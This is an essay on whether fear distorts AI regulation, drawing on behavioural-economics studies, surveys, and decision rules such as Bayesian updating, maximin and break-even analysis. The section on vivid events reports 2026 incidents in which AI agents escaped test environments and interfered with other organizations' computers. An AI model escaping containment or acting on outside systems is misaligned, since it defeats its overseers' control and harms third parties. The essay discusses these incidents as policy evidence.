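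In *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (American Enterprise Institute, 2025), Bronwyn Howell bases her argument on a different bias, attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question unknowingly answer an easier one. Her example is the British law of 1865 that required a person with a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle. She argues that lawmakers were treating the new machines as though they could bolt like horses. She thinks regulators are now making the same mistake by applying rules suited to older, more predictable software to systems such as ChatGPT. She also says, without giving figures, that the red flag laws eventually caused more injuries because people had not learned how fast the vehicles could go.

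The mistake Howell describes can also make rules too weak, as seems to have happened with the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents". According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, legislators had written the definition of that term for AI products with specific uses, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. Read literally, the definition seems to leave out many cyberattacks by a model, because they damage no physical property. The European Commission has since issued guidance that covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance is not binding.

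The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson makes the broadest version of the argument that exaggerated fear drives regulation. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he argues that people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it. The Catholic Church, for example, first hailed the printing press as a "divine art" and later feared it as a threat to its authority. Instead of regulating each new technology, he would rely on general laws against fraud and injury, which judges can adapt case by case. Drawing on public choice, he also warns that the biggest technology companies will shape the rules meant to restrain them. As an example of rules that favor large firms, he cites Mississippi's age-verification law for social media, which led the small platform Bluesky to leave the state.

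The Mississippi case is better evidence than the analogies because it concerns an actual law and an actual cost. But fear and regulatory capture are separate explanations. If large companies write the rules to suit themselves, public fear may explain why a law passes but not what it contains. Viscusi's experiments with judges showed that leaving matters to the courts does not remove bias.

### Does public worry become law?

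Voters' fears can distort policy only if politicians act on them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They showed respondents pairs of imaginary proposals that differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Respondents chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, about four times the gap on either of the other choices. That gap includes the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same aim, so when the aims differed, people chose safety roughly 61% of the time.

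Respondents clearly preferred safety, but this was hardly panic, and preferring safety is not the same as overestimating danger. Respondents who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it, the opposite of what one would expect if the support came from ignorance. But people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did. The survey does not show which group judges the risk better.

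Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that policy is "systematically misaligned with citizen demand". EU policy comes closest to what the public wants. The American approach, which favors innovation and leaves much to the market, is furthest from it, even though Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety. At least in the United States, then, the public's worries had not determined national policy by the end of 2025.

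The states were more active. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. These counts can't show overreaction, though they are sometimes the first thing people mention when they say regulation is out of control. They give a study group the same weight as a ban and combine laws against deepfakes with laws about rogue AI. Nearly every state has outlawed nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, and the harm in those is clear without exaggerating any risk. To show overreaction, critics would have to compare what each law costs with the harm it prevents, as Viscusi and Gayer did for the fuel-economy standards. The fact that only about one bill in eight passed doesn't prove restraint either.

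Election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California look like overreach. Federal courts blocked them because they were so broad that they could discourage parody and satire. In other states, politicians themselves slowed regulation. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill against algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado postponed a similar law it had already passed.

### Experiments on AI messages

Stories get legislators' attention. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. One story was about competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition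 software. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by recording who clicked on links and who registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control group, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective.

This supports the idea that a vivid case can put an issue on the agenda. But clicking on a link is very different from voting for a bill, and facts drew about as many clicks as stories did. If legislators do respond to vivid stories, the effect on regulation depends on who tells the stories, since one about losing to China is an argument for building AI faster.

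Alarming messages also affect the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The critics are therefore right that such narratives raise fear, but the experiments can't show whether participants ended up too worried or had not been worried enough before.

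Another common complaint is that such stories distract people from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against this effect on individuals, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also found the complaint largely unsupported. The effect on institutions is less certain. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not settle how such stories affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

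Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to start a mass movement. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that it has not produced sustained public mobilization and that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for groups that want more public engagement with AI, so they had good reason to hope the alarming messages worked.

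### Industry pressure

Public choice theory gives another reason to doubt that fear alone determines the rules. AI developers are a small group with a lot at stake, so they should be able to weaken rules that voters want. But Dickinson's warning about capture suggests that large firms may also welcome some rules, if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. *Rules for Robots* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for oversight of the most powerful AI tools while defending the industry against its critics.

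It is uncertain how much this lobbying achieves. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. Policy information from the lobbyists had no detectable effect on legislators' positions, but the same information did when it came from a legislative staffer. Legislators seem to discount information from people with an obvious stake in the outcome. The experiments did not test campaign money or threats to move jobs elsewhere, which may matter more. Industry pressure could offset public fear, but nobody has measured whether it offsets too little or too much.

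### Vivid events as evidence

In 2026, AI developers disclosed several incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped test environments or interfered with other organizations' computers. In response, a California executive order called for changes to the state's incident-reporting law so that developers would have to report such cases. A critic could attribute this response to the availability heuristic.

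A vivid event can still be good evidence. Kuran and Sunstein say that relying on memorable cases may be "entirely rational" for someone with limited information. Some skeptics about AI risk had also cited the lack of such cases as evidence. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued that the continued absence of strategic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism". A Bayesian update changes a belief in proportion to how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than another does. By the same reasoning, the arrival of such incidents is a reason to worry more.

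How much more can be worked out if one is willing to guess at the inputs. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the view that AI agents are hard to contain, and thinks the disclosed incidents are three times as likely if that view is true. The new probability is

(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.43

Moving from 20% to 43% is then the correct response. Moving to 90% would be an overreaction, and staying at 20% would also be a mistake. On this view, the bias is changing one's mind more than the evidence justifies, and an observer can't detect it just from the fact that officials acted after a frightening event.

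It is hard to know whether the incidents really are three times as likely. The best-known case happened during a test in which the developer had deliberately lowered the safeguards, so it may be weak evidence about products in ordinary use. More testing will also find more incidents even if the systems are no more dangerous. On the other hand, the public may hear of only some of the cases. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report at least one of its incidents to the European regulator. LawAI also warns that California's existing definition will often not cover an agent that escapes its test environment and commits a cyberattack, because most of the reportable categories require physical harm. In that respect, California's lawmakers were not cautious enough.

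There is better evidence of exaggeration in the case of Alar, a chemical that farmers sprayed on apples. In 1989 an environmental group estimated that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer, and demand for apples collapsed. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the group's figure. Kuran and Sunstein could call the scare exaggerated because they had a separate estimate to compare it with. A comparable estimate for AI agents would require data on how often they run without incident and under what safeguards, and developers hold most of that data.

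## Are grave AI risks neglected, and how should uncertain ones be weighed?

The availability heuristic can also make people worry too little, since nobody can recall a disaster that has never happened. Yudkowsky (2008) applied this reasoning to human extinction in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, 15 years before he made the airstrike proposal that critics of AI panic often quote.

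The closest evidence comes from flood plains, where people often refuse flood insurance even when subsidies put its price far below the fair value. A 1962 study suggested that the floods they had recently lived through set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. Dams and levees can make matters worse by preventing the small floods. People then feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the rare large floods do so much harm that average yearly damage rises.

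People are also bad at scaling their concern to the size of a problem. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, people would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In another, a 600-fold increase in the stated death rate from chlorinated water raised what people would pay only fourfold. If voters judge risks this way, a risk to billions of people may get little more attention than a risk to thousands.

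Yudkowsky also describes a social process that resembles an availability cascade in reverse. In a study published in 1969, experimenters let smoke into a room from under a door. Of the people sitting alone, 75% left to report it, but only 10% did when two of the experimenters' confederates sat with them and ignored the smoke. People who are unsure whether something is an emergency look at how others are reacting, and the others may look calm because they are also unsure and watching.

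Some experiments suggest that people can also overestimate risks. Business students about to travel to Bangkok would pay $17.19 on average for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for insurance on the whole trip, which includes that flight. A specific story can seem more likely than the broader event that includes it, so a detailed account of an AI takeover may sound more plausible than it should.

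These experiments provide real data, but they concern birds, water and smoke, so applying their findings to extinction is an inference. Yudkowsky warns against using such findings to dismiss opponents without first showing that they have the facts wrong: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?"

Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) extend this work to AI in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, and conclude that availability can bias judgments of risk in either direction. Someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may overrate the danger, while someone who keeps hearing from companies that their products are thoroughly tested may underrate it. They also worry that developers may fix the obvious harms before a launch without setting safety goals broad enough to catch the others. One of their remedies is to have teams list many possible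 risks before choosing which to work on. Their article is a literature review that proposes experiments to test whether these biases affect judgments about AI.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that politics as well as psychology explains the neglect of rare global catastrophes, which he calls the "uncommons". In the tragedy of the commons, people who share a fishery each have a reason to overfish it, but they can learn from experience to restrain themselves. People can't learn this way from rare global catastrophes. Wiener attributes their neglect to the lack of examples, to "mass numbing" (the failure to feel more as the number of victims grows), and to weak deterrence, since a company can't pay for damage beyond its assets and the catastrophe may leave no working court to hear the case.

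Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about these risks, whereas the public usually worries more than experts about dangers that people have lived through. Surveys on AI fit this loosely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Noetel (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that most people worry more about AI's immediate risks than about a future in which it threatens humanity. But these studies used different questions, and putting present harms first is sensible if they are much more likely. Neither study shows that the public worries too little.

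Statisticians can make the flood-plain mistake too. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) discuss what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can happen worse than what has already happened. A simple insurance model estimates expected losses by multiplying how often disasters occur by the average damage they do. If analysts enter only past disasters, unprecedented ones add nothing to the estimate.

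Even a recurring risk can stay hidden for a long time. Yudkowsky gives the example of an investment that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. On average it loses $10.20 a round, yet about two-thirds of people who watched 20 rounds would see only gains (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). An AI developer's record of safe releases could mislead in the same way.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency would publish the results and start again with a new story. The American terrorism insurance program already does something similar, and has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta.

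Carpenter and colleagues think this would reduce both complacency and overreaction, because underwriters would give implausible stories little weight. They support the idea with a mathematical model, not a trial. The Bangkok experiment raises some doubt, since the detail that makes a story useful to an underwriter may also make it seem more likely. Keeping the storytellers and underwriters independent, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend, would help only if the underwriters resist that effect.

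### Checks on action and inaction

American regulatory procedure may add to the neglect. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), a reform proposal, notes that the White House office that reviews regulations is good at stopping imprudent rules but does not evaluate what agencies choose to work on. An agency must usually defend the costs and benefits of a rule it writes, but if it ignores a catastrophic risk, it has no rule to defend. The proposal would have the same office examine catastrophic risks and possible responses. White House review of rules has since expanded, as the Office of Management and Budget's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) told historically independent regulators to start submitting their draft rules too.

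Even when an agency acts, it may be unable to quantify the catastrophe it wants to prevent. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, warns that leaving such outcomes out of the analysis can seriously skew it. A rule meant mainly to prevent a disaster would then appear to have costs but almost no benefits.

According to Viscusi and Gayer, the FDA tends to discount the harm from not acting. This makes it too cautious, because no drug reaches the market until the agency acts. Where companies can release AI models without anyone's approval, the same bias could make regulators too permissive, because they would discount the harm from failing to restrict a model.

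In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper and colleagues similarly argued that requiring too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and that the tobacco industry had used such demands to delay regulation. They wanted early rules to focus on producing evidence. This is a fair reply to the critics who want proof of a substantial problem first, since developers hold much of the relevant data and have little reason to publish the worst of it. But we can't infer from the history of tobacco that AI is as dangerous as cigarettes, or from the history of jazz that it is harmless.

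### Ambiguity and the value of learning

Whether a risk is neglected or exaggerated depends on how much weight it deserves. Viscusi and Gayer would weigh an uncertain risk by its average estimate. In their example, car A has a known defect risk of 2 in 1,000, while car B, which is newer, is equally likely to have a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 3 in 1,000. Car B's average risk is also 2 in 1,000, so they regard the cars as equally risky. People generally prefer car A, an example of ambiguity aversion that Viscusi and Gayer call irrational. They see the same bias in the pressure to regulate genetically modified food and in the EPA's treatment of nanoparticles.

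They accept risk aversion but distinguish it from ambiguity aversion. A homeowner may sensibly pay $1,000 for insurance against an expected loss of $800, because losing the house would be so bad. But they think she should not care whether the chance of a lightning strike is exactly 1 in 10,000 or only averages that.

The average risk estimate can be much higher than the most likely one. Suppose an official is 90% sure that a technology's risk of disaster is 1 in 100,000 but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The average is then about 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times the figure she thinks most likely, almost entirely because her main view might be wrong. An official who follows Viscusi and Gayer's rule and uses the average therefore can't ignore a pessimistic minority of experts unless she is nearly certain that they are mistaken.

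Viscusi and Gayer limit this rule to decisions made once. Where people can learn and change course, they think policy should lean towards the uncertain option, because a patient who tries a new drug can keep taking it if it works and switch if it doesn't. They give no figures for this, but their car example is easy to extend. Suppose a driver chooses a car in each of two periods, the defect risks apply to each period, and she learns car B's true risk after the first. Her total risks per 1,000 are:

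- Car A in both periods: 2 + 2 = 4
- Car B first, then car A if B turns out to be worse: 2 + (1 + 2) / 2 = 3.5

She bears an average risk of 2 in the first period either way. In the second, she has an even chance of keeping a car with a risk of 1 or going back to one with a risk of 2, which averages 1.5. The uncertainty has become an advantage because she can keep the car if it turns out to be safer and give it up if it doesn't.

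The advantage disappears if she can't switch, because the second period then averages (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 and the total is 4 again. But if someone else can test car B during the first period, she can drive car A while she waits and then commit to the better car, for a total of 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. Learning therefore favors trying the uncertain option when the decision is reversible, and waiting when it isn't.

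A company can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make the model work. The same uncertain model might therefore justify a trial if the company hosts it and a delay if the company would publish its weights. Delay also leaves people without a useful AI system while they wait, whereas in the car example both cars get the driver to work. If the benefits they miss outweigh the half a defect per 1,000 that waiting prevents, it is better not to wait.

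The economists Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles modeled AI systems whose harm to outsiders is uncertain. In their model, mandatory testing alone does not produce the best outcome for society, but combining it with legal liability for the harm comes close when tests are cheap.

The two-period calculations also assume that people learn the truth in time. A driver can't tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 3 in 1,000 from owning one car, so she depends on records from thousands of others. Viscusi and Gayer themselves mention diethylstilbestrol, a drug for pregnant women that caused birth defects in their children and later in their grandchildren. By the time anyone knew of the harm, women who had already taken the drug could not benefit from switching to another.

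Viscusi and Gayer say that the chance to learn favors the uncertain option even when the bad outcome is death. This is plausible for medicines, where doctors can learn from one patient's death before treating the next. But a disaster that kills everyone leaves no one to learn from it, and surviving one period reveals almost nothing about whether the risk was 1 or 3 in 1,000. Wiener argues that the best case for precaution against rare catastrophes is that people can't learn from them, not that they are uncertain.

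The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating artificial intelligence in a world of uncertainty* recommends rules for particular uses of AI, together with ways of redressing harm when it occurs. This approach suits a biased hiring program, whose victims can be compensated and whose owner can fix it. Its main weakness is that it offers much less against a harm that nobody could repair or compensate for.

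### Maximin and the extinction estimates

Some writers would give the worst case more weight than its average probability implies. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) argues that policymakers should use maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, when a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can calculate the odds precisely. Tokson considers AI a prime example and called California's SB 1047 a small step in the right direction. The bill, which the governor later vetoed, would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models.

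Tokson was answering the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the newsletter *AI Snake Oil* and argued that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. By Tokson's account, they thought such an extinction would be too unlike any past event for history to guide predictions. They also started from the principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replied that this principle would invalidate many existing laws, and that governments already act on rough guesses about pandemics and climate change.

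Tokson splits the risk of human extinction from AI into three parts to show that it can be estimated: people build AI more capable than humans, the AI does not share human goals, and it then displaces humanity. Each part has partial precedents. Computers already beat people at chess, existing AI systems have pursued the wrong goals, and invasive species have wiped out native ones. An analyst would estimate the probability of each part and multiply the three.

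Tokson is right that the precedents are relevant, but multiplying three probabilities does not make the result reliable. If reasonable people's estimates of each range from 10% to 90%, the product ranges from 0.1% to 73%. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of Tokson's precedents and still say that this range is too wide to be useful.

Tokson also relies on a survey in which, by his account, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. Expert agreement is some evidence, but experts may not mean their numbers literally. If the 24 risks in Noetel's survey were independent and each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. The risks surely overlap, which would lower that figure, but probably few of the experts had worked out what their separate answers implied together.

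The standard objection to maximin is that it ignores how likely the worst case is and what people give up to avoid it. Someone who followed it strictly would never cross a road to collect a large prize. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein considers cases where nobody can assign probabilities, possibly including some AI risks. He sees the appeal of maximin there, but also serious problems if removing the worst case would impose high costs, eliminate large benefits or "miracles", or create new uncertain risks. When avoiding one such risk creates another, maximin can fail to settle the choice. For example, if an AI system might cause a disaster but might also help prevent a pandemic, banning it also has a terrible worst case.

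The usual reply is that maximin applies only in special circumstances, and Tokson restricts it to nontrivial risks of catastrophe. But deciding which risks are nontrivial already requires a rough judgment of probability. Tokson also allows that regulation would be unjustified if the innovation likely to be lost outweighed the harm prevented, which strict maximin would not allow. And a law like SB 1047 would at most make a catastrophe less likely. The worst possible outcome would stay the same, so maximin gives no reason to pass it. Tokson's real argument seems to be that meaningfully reducing a catastrophic risk is worth a good deal, which requires only ordinary cost-benefit reasoning.

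*Big bang, low bar* argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion, including the benefits people forgo. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, the rule is worthwhile when it lowers the disaster's probability by more than one percentage point. If the damage would be $10 trillion, the threshold falls to a tenth of a point.

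Working backwards in this way is called break-even analysis. Viscusi and Gayer note that the Department of Homeland Security often uses it for terrorism because the department lacks a good estimate of the risk. The method partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, since an official doesn't need a precise probability of extinction if every credible estimate of the reduction falls on the same side of the threshold. When the estimates fall on both sides, as they may well for the gravest AI risks, the method is inconclusive. Officials also have to estimate how much a particular rule would reduce the risk, which surveys about the chance of extinction don't measure.
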